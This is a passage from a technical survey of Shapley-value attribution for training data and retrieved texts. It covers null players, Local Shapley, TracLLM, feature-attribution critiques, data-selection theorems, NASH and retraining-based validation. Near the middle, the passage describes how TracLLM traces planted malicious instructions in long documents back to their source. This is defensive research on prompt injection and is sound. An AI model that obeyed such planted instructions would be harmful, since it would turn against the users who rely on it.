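This cancellation can't happen if the value function is monotone, meaning that it never falls when a text is added. Every marginal contribution is then zero or positive, and the Shapley formula gives each one a positive weight. Their weighted sum is zero only if every contribution is zero, so a text that scores zero must be a null player. The proof also works without monotonicity if all of that text's contributions have the same sign.

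Under a monotone value function, a Shapley score of zero is much stronger evidence that a text contributes nothing than a leave-one-out score of zero. A zero Shapley score means that removing the text makes no difference, whichever other texts are also removed. When either of two texts, A or B, is enough to answer the question, each has a leave-one-out score of zero because the other remains, although removing both ruins the answer.

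### Small scores

Real scores are more often tiny than exactly zero. If none of a text's marginal contributions is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, neither is its score, because the weights in the Shapley formula add up to 1:

$$|\phi_i| \le \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\, \bigl|v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

Many tiny scores can add up to a lot. If 100,000 texts each add 0.00001 to the value of any coalition, each scores 0.00001 and their scores sum to 1. A payment system that rounded scores to four decimal places would pay nothing for any of them. A publisher that owned 30,000 of these texts would lose 0.3 units of credit. Scoring its whole collection as one player would avoid the problem.

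A tiny score also doesn't rule out a large contribution. With ten texts, each coalition of four other texts has a weight of 1/1,260 in a text's score. If a text turns failure into success in exactly one such coalition and changes nothing in any other, its score is 1/1,260, about 0.0008, although its largest contribution is 1. If we estimated the score from 100 random arrival orders, we would miss that coalition about 92% of the time and get a score of zero.

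The weights are larger for the empty coalition and for the coalition of all the other texts, at $1/n$ each. If the value function is monotone, a text's leave-one-out score is therefore at most $n$ times its Shapley value. For example, if one of ten texts has a Shapley value of 0.01, deleting only that text can't lower the value function by more than 0.1.

*Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (2026) studies players who save money by building a shared network. In these games, a score of zero also implies a null player, and comparing a few connection costs is enough to identify one. There is no obvious shortcut for a language model, so checking one of ten retrieved texts directly requires comparing 512 pairs of coalitions.

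### Random outputs and the meaning of absence

These proofs assume that $v$ always gives the same number for the same coalition. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine how this affects the axioms. They run the model on parts of a prompt and measure how similar each output is to the output from the full prompt.

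One method runs the model again every time the Shapley formula needs a value, so the scores may not add up to the difference in value between the full prompt and the empty one. In any arrival order, the value of each intermediate coalition is added once and subtracted once, and two random draws of that value usually don't cancel. The other method stores the first result for each coalition and reuses it. This makes $v$ a fixed function, so the scores add up exactly to that difference.

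Naudot and colleagues prove that both methods satisfy the null-player axiom, but for fresh runs this guarantees a score of zero only when every measured difference is zero. A text with no influence on the model will rarely meet this condition, because two random answers to the same prompt tend to differ.

Storing the results makes the scores add up, but a useless text can still get a nonzero score. The stored value for A alone comes from one random answer and the stored value for A with C comes from another, so any difference between them counts as a contribution by C. Suppose there are ten texts, and the grade for any coalition varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.3. With or without stored results, the exact formula then gives a useless text a score that is zero on average but has a standard deviation of about 0.065.

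If the value function has no randomness, a text that never changes the value receives exactly zero credit. The probability of the original answer is one such function. Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, also avoids randomness. For training texts, the royalty scheme averages over several training runs, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

Whether a text scores zero also depends on how its absence is defined. The model still has a valid input when every retrieved text is deleted, and Naudot and colleagues use its response to an empty prompt as the baseline. If the model can already answer correctly at that baseline, a page that states the answer may score zero.

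When we leave out a training text, we have to choose whether to retrain for fewer steps or for the same number of steps on the remaining texts. This choice can determine whether the text is a null player. If the text only repeats what many others contain, leaving it out may do no harm when the number of steps stays the same, but slight harm when training is shorter.

A text is a null player only if adding it leaves the value of every coalition of other texts unchanged, and nearly all of those coalitions are hypothetical. With ten retrieved texts, checking one text takes 512 comparisons, only one of which involves the prompt the model actually received. With 1,000 training texts, it takes $2^{999}$ comparisons, which is too many to run, so a zero for a language model's training text always rests on a sample of coalitions or on an assumption about the model.

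### What a zero means for different value functions

When the value is the log-probability of the original answer, exact zeros almost never occur. Adding even an irrelevant page shifts the probabilities a little, and the page's score is zero only if those shifts cancel exactly. This value function also isn't monotone, since a page that supports a different answer makes the original one less probable. When a method based on it reports an exact zero, the cause is usually rounding or the fitting procedure. ContextCite's zeros, for example, come from its penalty on large weights.

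Under In-Run Data Shapley's first-order approximation, a text contributes the same amount to every coalition in a batch, so a gradient product of zero means the text is a null player at that step. But the final score is the sum over all steps, so a text that scores 0.2 early in training and −0.2 later gets zero credit, although it affected the model's prediction of the target at both points.

Key-point support gives the clearest zeros. In MaxShapley, the scoring method of Patel and colleagues, the value of a coalition never falls when a text joins, provided the weights are not negative. A text also receives at least $1/n$ of every slice of support that it reaches, since at most $n$ texts share the slice. Its score therefore satisfies

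$$\phi_i \ge \frac{1}{n} \sum_j w_j\, s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its support for key point $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that key point. A text gets zero only if it supports no key point with a positive weight. If one of six texts has a support of 0.3 for one of two equally weighted key points, it scores at least 0.025, even if every other text supports that point better.

This guarantee depends on the judge's support scores, so a wrong support score of 0 produces a wrong credit of zero. The judge's scale has no step between 0 and 0.3, so a page with a fragment of useful information may be scored 0. Even a correct zero shows only a lack of support, and the text may still have influenced the answer.

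### Zeros by construction in Local Shapley

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, decide in advance which training examples can receive credit. For each prediction, they choose a support set $R$ of examples that they take to be able to affect it. They then replace the value function with a projected one:

$$v^R(S) = v(S \cap R).$$

The method drops every example outside $R$ before it trains the model on a coalition. Adding an outside example to $S$ therefore can't change the projected value, so it is a null player and scores zero by construction. The calculation assumes this zero and can't test it. Dropping the outside examples makes the calculation faster, because a prediction with ten examples in its support set has only 1,024 coalitions, however many other examples the training data contain.

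To bound the error this causes, Yang and colleagues assume that outside examples barely interact with those in the support set. Write $\Delta_i(S)$ for what example $i$ adds to coalition $S$. Their stability assumption is that for every example $i$ in $R$, there are numbers $\ell_i(u) \ge 0$ such that

$$\bigl|\Delta_i(S \cup U) - \Delta_i(S)\bigr| \le \sum_{u \in U} \ell_i(u)$$

for every coalition $S$ of other examples in $R$ and every set $U$ of examples outside it. An outside example $u$ can thus change what $i$ adds by at most $\ell_i(u)$, and the effects of several outside examples can at most add up.

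The error in the score of $i$ is then at most half the total outside interaction:

$$\bigl|\phi_i(v) - \phi_i(v^R)\bigr| \le \frac{1}{2} \sum_{u \notin R} \ell_i(u).$$

To prove this, we use the same random arrival order for both games. The contributions of $i$ can differ only because of outside examples that arrive before $i$, and each outside example has probability 1/2 of doing so. With 1,000 outside examples and interactions of 0.0001 each, the error is at most 0.05.

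This bound covers only the examples inside the support set. An example outside it gets zero credit, so the error equals its true score. Suppose 100,000 outside examples each add 0.00001 to any coalition, regardless of which others are in it. They don't interact with the support set, so the bound is zero and the inside scores are exactly right, but the outside examples together lose 1 unit of credit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the local scores add up to the value of the support set, which may differ from the value of all the data. One extra calculation, $v(N) - v(R)$, gives this difference, though positive and negative outside contributions can cancel out in it.

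The stability assumption is also stronger than it looks. Yang and colleagues support it by showing that in regularised models, whose training penalises large parameters, the interaction between two examples shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the coalition's size. But the numbers $\ell_i(u)$ must be valid for every coalition, including very small ones, where adding a single example can change the model a lot.

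Locality is exact when examples outside the support set can't affect the prediction in any coalition. A nearest-neighbour model has this property if it uses only examples within a fixed distance. An ordinary $K$-nearest-neighbour model doesn't, because a distant example can become one of the $K$ nearest when nearer ones are missing. In the earlier example with $K = 1$, the exact scores from nearest to farthest were 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. If the support set contained only the nearest example, the scores would be 1, 0 and 0.

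Deep networks are only approximately local because all their training examples adjust the same parameters. For these networks, Yang and colleagues propose a support set of the training examples whose internal representations are closest to that of the test case. If a language model were asked a question about medicine, ordinary prose from which it learned grammar would receive zero credit if other texts matched the question more closely.

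They tested the method on four kinds of model, none of them a language model. For a weighted nearest-neighbour model that recognises handwritten digits, they compared the local scores with estimates that used all the data:

| Size of support set | Correlation with scores from all the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

With a randomly chosen support set, the correlation was only 0.12. On a graph neural network, which learns from items linked in a network, the correlation was 0.52 with a support set based on the links, but only 0.14 with one chosen by a decision tree. The support set therefore has to match how the model works, which is much harder to establish for a language model than for a nearest-neighbour model.

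### When important texts must score above zero

A guarantee in the other direction would ensure that no important text gets zero credit. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proves one for a method that traces an answer back to the texts in a long prompt. The method can be used to investigate attacks in which someone hides instructions in a document. In one test, it searched 303 Reddit comments and picked out the joke comment behind a well-known Google answer that recommended putting glue on pizza.

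TracLLM splits the prompt into groups of texts and computes a Shapley value for each group. It keeps the $K$ groups with the highest scores, splits each in half and repeats the process until only single texts remain. In the proof, a coalition has value 1 if the model writes exactly the original output and 0 otherwise.

The theorem assumes that there is a set of important texts $T^*$ such that the model writes the output either exactly when all of them are present or exactly when at least one is. These are the patterns of the two bridge questions. If $K$ is at least the number of texts in $T^*$, the theorem guarantees that TracLLM's final list includes all of them.

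The proof shows that every group with an important text scores above zero. Such a group adds 1 when it arrives first if one important text is enough for the output, or when it arrives last if the output needs all of them. Contributions are never negative in either case, so these gains can't be canceled. A group without important texts is a null player and scores zero. At most $K$ groups contain important texts, so all of these groups survive each round.

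This guarantee fails for the mixed pattern, in which the answer needs L and either R1 or R2. Suppose there are eight texts with $K = 3$, and the first round puts L and R1 in the same group. That group is enough to produce the answer, so it gets all the credit. The group with R2 scores zero, ties with the useless groups and may be discarded. R2 would have scored 1/6 as a separate player. Grouping texts can therefore reduce a positive score to zero even when the value function is monotone.

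The theorem also assumes exact Shapley values and an output that doesn't vary at random. Wang, Zou and colleagues use greedy decoding, but they estimate the scores from sampled orders and usually measure the probability of the output instead of checking for an exact match. They also average only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%. This would give credit to a text whose gains and losses cancel, like text 1 in the bridge example, but the resulting scores are no longer Shapley values.

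In one experiment, a malicious instruction was inserted five times into long documents from MuSiQue, and TracLLM was used to find the passages behind the wrong answer. On average, 94% of the passages it listed contained part of the instruction, and the lists covered 77% of all such passages. These figures imply that there were about a fifth more such passages than the lists could hold, so the theorem's condition on $K$ often didn't hold. Leave-one-out covered only 13%, because deleting one copy of the instruction left the others in place. Scoring each passage by how probable the output was with that passage alone did as well as TracLLM, and took about 4 seconds per document instead of 404. Testing combinations was unnecessary because each copy of the instruction was enough to cause the wrong answer.

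### Relevant inputs that score zero

Joao Marques-Silva and co-authors have argued since 2023 that Shapley values can mislead people about which inputs a model used. Their work is about features, such as a patient's age or weight, rather than texts. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) stresses that an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

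*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that a relevant feature can score zero while an irrelevant one gets credit for the same prediction. In an example from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. These scores are exact Shapley values, so better sampling wouldn't help.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the simplest case, a model with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is always 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is −1/2 when $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$. We want to explain the output of 1 when both inputs are 1. The usual value function fixes the inputs in the coalition and averages the output over all values of the other inputs.

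| Inputs we fix at 1 | Average output | Is an output of 1 guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | No |
| $x_1$ | 1 | Yes |
| $x_2$ | 5/4 | No |
| Both | 1 | Yes |

Fixing $x_1$ guarantees the output, so $x_1$ is the only relevant input. Yet its contributions cancel, giving it a Shapley value of $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \frac{3}{4}) + \frac{1}{2}(1 - \frac{5}{4}) = 0$, while the irrelevant $x_2$ scores 1/4. Subtracting the starting value of 3/4 gives coalition values of 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which are the values in the bridge example from the start of the section divided by four.

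The problem isn't limited to models with yes-or-no inputs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a continuous model in which the relevant input again scores zero and the irrelevant one scores 1/2. They and *The Explanation Game* (2025) blame the value function, not Shapley's averaging rule, and their solution is to change the value function:

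$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the inputs in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This function is monotone, since fixing more inputs can't undo a guarantee. Any input that scores zero is therefore a null player, and it remains to show that the null players are exactly the irrelevant inputs. If an input belongs to a minimal set that guarantees the prediction, adding it to the rest of that set raises the value from 0 to 1. Conversely, if adding an input to some set creates a guarantee, every minimal guaranteeing set within the enlarged set contains that input. In the example, $x_1$ now scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0.

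The usual value function can be defended as a measure of how the expected output changes as we learn the inputs. Someone who knows nothing about the inputs expects an output of 3/4, and learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises this to 5/4. Giving $x_2$ some credit is reasonable if we want to explain that change, but misleading if people read the score as a measure of which inputs determined the prediction.

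Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the new value function makes scores NP-hard to compute for some classifiers whose usual scores are easy to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that this difficulty is unavoidable because deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers. No fast method can therefore give zero to exactly the irrelevant features unless P = NP.

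A function that takes less computation averages how often the prediction stays the same, without requiring a guarantee that it will. Létoffé and colleagues tested this on 112 predictions from six small decision trees. The standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of them, and the modified version did so in none. But this function isn't monotone, so the results don't prove that such errors never happen.

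For larger models, Létoffé and colleagues sample arrival orders and check each guarantee only against a sample of data. A zero then means that the program found no case in which the feature mattered. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's, scoring agreement from 0 to 1 with more weight on the top-ranked features. Average agreement ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is fair for the digits but not for the irises.

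We could use the same kind of value function for retrieved texts. A coalition would be worth 1 if the model gives the original answer from every set of retrieved texts that contains it, and 0 otherwise. With ten texts, this takes only the 1,024 runs that exact Shapley values already require. In the bridge example, any prompt with text 1 leads to the answer "the 1930s", so text 1 gets all the credit and text 2, which has the better information, gets none. The scores correctly identify the page that determined the answer, but they don't reward better information. They are also fragile, because a single odd answer to one combination of texts reduces the value of every smaller coalition within it to 0.

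## Whether the scores predict the effect of removing or adding texts

A text's score may not predict the effect of removing it, though people often expect an answer to get worse without its highest-scoring text. In the bridge questions, A scores 1/2 whether or not the model can still give the answer without it. For sets of texts, the scores may not even show which set is better. This matters to a developer who can train on only half of the available texts and plans to choose the highest scorers.

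### Many games with the same scores

Shapley scores alone don't determine the effect of removing several texts. Suppose four texts cover two topics, and a coalition is worth the number of topics it covers. Texts 1 and 2 cover one topic, and texts 3 and 4 cover the other. When the texts are added in random order, the first on each topic earns 1 and the second earns 0, so every text scores 1/2. The scores would be the same if texts 1 and 3 covered one topic and texts 2 and 4 the other. But removing texts 1 and 2 lowers the total value by 1 in the first grouping and by 0 in the second.

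| Pair | Sum of scores | Value when topics are (1,2) and (3,4) | Value when topics are (1,3) and (2,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Someone who can keep two texts can't tell from the scores alone whether 1 and 3 are a good choice. Each text's score is 1 from its own unanimity game minus 1/2 from the game it shares with the other text on its topic. Regrouping the texts changes which ones share a game but leaves the scores the same.

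Such coincidences are unavoidable because the Shapley formula reduces the $2^n - 1$ free values of a value function on $n$ texts, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$, to $n$ scores. The formula is linear, so there are $2^n - n - 1$ independent ways to change the value function without changing any score, or 11 for four texts and 1,013 for ten. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a family of three-text games in which the three pairs can have any values while every text scores zero.

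Someone who has run the model on every coalition can look up the effect of removing any group, so this loss may not matter to them. It does matter when a platform publishes only the scores, or when a shortcut such as the nearest-neighbour formula computes them without evaluating any coalitions.

### Choosing training data by score

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* turns the information loss into a theorem. Suppose we know the exact scores and must decide which of two training sets, $S_1$ or $S_2$, gives the better model. A decision rule that uses only the scores has two success rates. One is its lowest chance of being right, over all value functions with those preferences, when $S_1$ is at least as good. The other is its lowest chance when $S_2$ is better. The theorem states that

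$$\text{rate}_1 + \text{rate}_2 \le 1.$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with both rates equal to 1/2. The proof generalises the four-text example. For any list of scores, one value function with those scores gives $S_1$ the higher value and another gives $S_2$ the higher value, and the rule must give the same answer for both. The proof requires at least three texts, and it doesn't apply to comparing the full set with the empty set, because efficiency determines that comparison.

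According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, the result extends to leave-one-out scores and Banzhaf values. But leave-one-out scores must be an exception when each of the two sets being compared is the full collection minus one text, because by definition they show which of those sets is better.

The theorem covers every possible value function, including many that no training algorithm would produce. It rules out a general guarantee, but the scores may still work on real data. They do work when a dataset mixes clean and bad examples and replacing a bad example with a clean one never makes the model worse, whatever else is in the training set. Every clean example then scores at least as high as every bad one. If there are $k$ clean examples, they are also the best set of size $k$, because we can turn any other set of that size into them by replacing its bad examples one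 at a time.

The scores also select well if the value function has the form

$$v(S) = f\Bigl(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Bigr),$$

where each example has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ never decreases. Replacing an example with one of larger weight can't lower the value, so the scores follow the weights, and the top $k$ examples form a best set for every $k$. Some real models fit this description. A kernel method for yes-or-no questions adds up a vote from each training example, weighted by its similarity to the test case, and answers according to the sign of the total. Whether it gets one test case right depends only on whether a sum of fixed weights is large enough.

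The four-text game doesn't have this form. In the first grouping, texts 1 and 3 together are worth more than texts 1 and 2, so text 3 would need a larger weight than text 2. But texts 2 and 4 together are worth more than texts 3 and 4, so text 2 would need a larger weight than text 3.

The team tested selection with logistic regression, a simple classifier. At each training-set size, they compared the highest-scoring examples with 50,000 random sets. On clean data, the top-scoring examples did only slightly better than the average random set, or did worse. When the team mislabelled some examples, the top-scoring ones did much better, and with many wrong labels they came close to or beat the best of the random sets. This fits Ghorbani and Zou's finding that the scores can identify mislabelled examples. That ability is less useful to a developer choosing among well-edited archives, who mainly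 needs to know which texts complement one another.

A developer can check in advance whether the scores are likely to select data well. Estimating Shapley values already requires the values of many coalitions, and these can also be used to fit the best function of the form above. The team measured the fit by dividing the remaining squared error by the variance of $v$. Across 200 versions of each dataset with different numbers of wrong labels, selection worked well when this ratio was small, but the results were unpredictable when it was large. The check is less reliable for comparing datasets from different fields.

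### A separate game for each test case

Tian and colleagues argue that Data Shapley can select data well if it stops combining all the test cases into one game. They first define when scores are informative. Draw a set $M$ of $m$ examples at random. The value function is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-Shapley-informative at size $m$ if, for some function $f$,

$$\Pr\Bigl[\,\bigl|v(M) - f\bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i \in M} \phi_i\bigr)\bigr| \le \varepsilon\Bigr] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

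In words, $f$ predicts the value from the sum of the scores to within $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. In the four-text game, every pair has the same sum, so $f$ must predict the same value for all six pairs. Predicting 2 is exactly right for four of them, so the game is $(0, 1/3)$-informative at size 2.

Their method, NASH, defines a separate game for each case in the validation set, the test cases that developers use to check a model. A coalition is worth 1 if the model trained on it gets that case right, and 0 otherwise. By additivity, averaging an example's scores over all the cases gives its usual score. The separate scores need no extra training because each trained model is run on every case anyway. In one dataset, two training examples both had an overall score of 0.0036, but their scores on individual cases had a correlation of only 0.176, so they helped with largely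 different cases.

The theory behind NASH assumes consistent players, meaning that each training example is either good or bad for a given validation case. Adding a good example to a coalition never turns a right prediction wrong, and adding a bad example never turns a wrong one right. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 contributions for each pair of a training example and a validation case in a dataset called Wind. The median rate of violations of this assumption was about 2 in 10,000. But a single example rarely changes a prediction. With 200 training examples and scores that add up to 1, the average contribution is 0.005, so violations are more common among the contributions that change a prediction than the raw rate suggests.

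From this assumption, they derive a threshold for each case. A random training set should get the case right if its scores add up to at least the threshold, and wrong otherwise, with a probability of error of at most

$$\delta = \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8V + \frac{4}{3}\phi_{\max}\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the difference in average total score between the sets that lead to a correct answer on the case and those that lead to a wrong one, $V$ is the variance of the total score, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest absolute score of any example.

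This bound is much weaker than Tian and colleagues suggest. In an example with $\gamma = 0.25$, $V = 0.0109$ and $\phi_{\max} = 0.0105$, they put $\delta$ at about 0.004, but the formula gives about 0.5. More generally, if a random set gets the case right with probability $p$, then $\gamma^2$ can't exceed $V/(p(1-p))$. For $p = 1/2$, this makes $\delta$ at least 0.6, which is worse than a coin toss. The bound is useful only for cases that nearly all random sets get right or nearly all get wrong, so the argument for NASH depends on its experiments.

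The scores don't reveal the threshold either. In the bridge questions, a total score of 1/2 is enough in one game and too little in the other. Estimating every threshold would take many more training runs, so NASH uses a smooth curve instead. It looks for the set $M$ of a given size that maximises

$$\sum_{q} -\exp\Bigl(-\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_{i,q}\Bigr),$$

where $\phi_{i,q}$ is the score of example $i$ on validation case $q$, and $\lambda$ is a setting. The curve rises steeply when a case has little support and flattens as support grows, so NASH favours examples that help with neglected cases. Simply adding up the scores over all cases would bring back ordinary selection by top score.

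To apply this to the four texts, we treat each topic as a separate case, so a text scores 1/2 on its own topic and 0 on the other. With $\lambda = 2$ and the first grouping, the objective is $-2e^{-1} \approx -0.74$ for texts 1 and 3 and $-e^{-2} - 1 \approx -1.14$ for texts 1 and 2, so NASH picks one text from each topic. After regrouping, the scores for each topic change, and NASH again picks a pair worth 2. It avoids the information loss by keeping a score for each text on each topic instead of one score per text.

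The software builds the set by starting with no examples and repeatedly adding the one that raises the total most. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples, with 5,000 validation cases, took about 53 seconds once the scores were available.

Tian and colleagues tested NASH with small classifiers trained on up to 200 examples and with two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned the language models to classify sentences or pairs of sentences, selecting training examples from sets of 2,490 to 25,000. Retraining the language models for every coalition would have taken too much computation, so they estimated those models' scores with a mathematical approximation of fine-tuning.

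In all six main experiments, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every training-set size. On the language tasks, it also beat influence functions and two other methods based on the model's gradients or internal representations. When the team mislabeled up to 30% of the examples in some datasets, ordinary Data Shapley improved relative to random selection, but NASH stayed ahead. These results are for accuracy on the validation set. NASH had used the individual cases in that set to choose the data, so its lead may be smaller on new cases.

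### The limit for input features

The theorem about comparing training sets follows earlier work on input features, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, as efficiency requires. It is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models equal the same weighted sum of its scores for the individual models, which includes additivity. Two such methods are SHAP, which assigns Shapley values to features, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

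Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, even for moderately rich families of models, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under the theorem's assumptions, a test's guaranteed chance of detecting an effect from the scores when there is one, plus its guaranteed chance of correctly reporting no effect when there is none, can't be more than 1.

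For example, suppose a model has one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 10 at the actual input. Completeness requires the score to be 10, whether increasing the input slightly more would raise the output or lower it. The score measures the total change from the baseline, so it doesn't show the effect of a small change from the current input.

These theorems concern how a fixed model responds to its input features. They don't apply directly to training texts, because leaving one out produces a different model. They also fit retrieved texts imperfectly, because a document is normally either in the prompt or out of it. But Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, which works well for retrieved texts. To find out what happens without three particular documents, an engineer can delete them and run the model once,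 or several times if its answers vary.

### Testing the predictions by retraining

For training texts, the direct test is to retrain the model on different subsets. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw random subsets $S$ of the training data, often half the full set each, and choose some test cases, or queries. For each query $q$, they add up the scores $a_{i,q}$ of the texts in $S$ to predict how well a model trained on $S$ will do. They then train models on $S$ and record their average result, $F_q(S)$. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results,

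$$\text{LDS} = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \operatorname{Corr}_S\Bigl(\operatorname{rank} \sum_{i \in S} a_{i,q},\; \operatorname{rank} F_q(S)\Bigr),$$

averaged over $Q$ queries. A score of 1 means the predictions put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means no relationship. In the four-text game, the prediction for every pair is 1, so there is no order to compare.

A low score may be partly the fault of the test. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, separate three sources of error. One is chance in training, because two models trained on the same subset may give different results. If $\lambda$ now stands for the variance due to this noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, then averaging $R$ retrainings per subset gives an ordinary correlation of

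$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without training noise. Adding more subsets doesn't fix this. The table shows the median $\lambda$ for three models, along with the highest correlation that even perfect predictions could reach according to this formula.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | Limit with 1 retraining per subset | Limit with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
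| ResNet-9, small photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, questions paired with sentences | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The image model is the noisiest, probably because each training run starts from scratch, while the two language models always start from the same pretrained parameters. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise by comparing two or more retrainings on the same subset, then correct for it. With this correction, they reproduced the result usually obtained from five retrainings per subset, using two to five times fewer retrainings in total.

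The attribution method is another source of error, because its scores may depend on which trained model it uses and on random steps in the calculation. Averaging the scores from several models reduces this noise. In most cases, two sets of scores were enough to predict how well a larger average would do, with an error of less than 0.01.

The remaining error comes from testing only a limited number of subsets. With $M$ subsets, the usual estimate of the rank correlation is off by $3(\tau - \rho)/(M+1)$ on average, where $\rho$ is the true rank correlation and $\tau$ is the true Kendall's tau. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove this bias, but a simple formula does. On the image model, 32 subsets with the correction gave as accurate an estimate as 96 without it.

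These corrections make the test fairer and reduce the computation it needs, but the predictions remain weak. EK-FAC, a fast approximation of influence functions, reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.464 on GPT-2, with scores averaged over ten models and five retrainings per subset. Removing the training noise would raise this only to roughly 0.48, so the predictions would still account for less than a quarter of the variation in the ranking of subsets.

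Vary and colleagues tested four gradient-based methods (EK-FAC, TRAK, SOURCE and TracIn), so none of these figures is for Shapley scores. TracIn is the most relevant to the Shapley value because it adds up products of gradients at saved points during training, much as first-order In-Run Data Shapley does at every step.

Scores that do well on random halves also may not predict the effect of removing the highest-scoring texts. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that removing a text, giving it slightly more weight and replacing part of the training mixture are different changes, so an estimate for one may be wrong for the others. Influence functions estimate the effect of a slight change in weight. Adding up the scores of many documents also doesn't give the effect of the whole group.

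Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and co-authors tried to make a small language model less toxic by using EK-FAC to find the documents responsible. Dropping the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Some harmless documents had scored high because they contained common function words or a few unusual tokens. Coalson and co-authors then discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens, which they chose using improved token-level scores, and toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The gradients contained useful information about toxicity that a single score per document had obscured.

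### Simple baselines on practical tasks

Calculating the linear datamodeling score requires retraining a model hundreds of times, which takes too much computation for large language models. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) therefore test attribution methods on tasks that developers might use them for. They compare methods based mainly on gradients with simpler alternatives, such as word overlap and the similarity of the model's internal representations. They don't test a Shapley method.

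The table gives some of the results. The first two rows show the model's accuracy in percent after training on the selected texts. The third shows how well each method found unsafe training examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The last two show the average share of the relevant evidence found among a method's 50 highest-scoring texts.

| Task | Random selection | Best simple alternative | Best attribution method |
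|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining texts, 1-billion-parameter model | 49.8 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Choosing fine-tuning examples for MMLU, a broad exam | 60.2 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Finding unsafe examples, Pythia-1B | – | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Tracing facts, Pythia-1B | – | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Tracing facts, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.625 | 0.626 |

No method was best at everything. For pretraining, the best choice in the table was a classifier that rates how educational a text is. It added about 7% to the computation, while comparing gradients took 11 times as much computation as random selection and gave a less accurate model. All the differences in accuracy were below one percentage point. On the MMLU test, three random selections ranged from 59.4% to 60.9%, so the best gradient method did no better than random selection.

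Unsafe examples were hard to find because the team had added examples of safe refusals to harmful requests. Gradient methods often mistook these refusals, which resembled the unsafe examples in topic and style, for unsafe examples. The refusals had little effect on classifiers designed to detect unsafe text.

Gradient methods did best at tracing facts. To stop methods from relying on shared words, Jiao and colleagues changed names in the evidence, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that the training texts taught a false but consistent version of each fact. On the small Pythia model, the gradient method LESS found half of the relevant evidence, compared with 38% for representation similarity. That advantage nearly disappeared on the larger Llama model. Jiao and colleagues also retrained the models without the texts that the methods had identified. Removing the texts picked by attribution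 methods changed the models' factual predictions the most, which is direct evidence that gradient-based scores can find training texts that matter for a particular fact.

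## Whether the same text gets the same score twice

The same text can get different scores. An exact Shapley value is fixed if the value of every coalition of texts is fixed, but in practice programs estimate it from a random sample of the orders in which texts could be added. Two training runs on the same data also produce different models, and a judge model may give different grades to equivalent answers. Extra computation removes only some of this variation.

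### Sampling error

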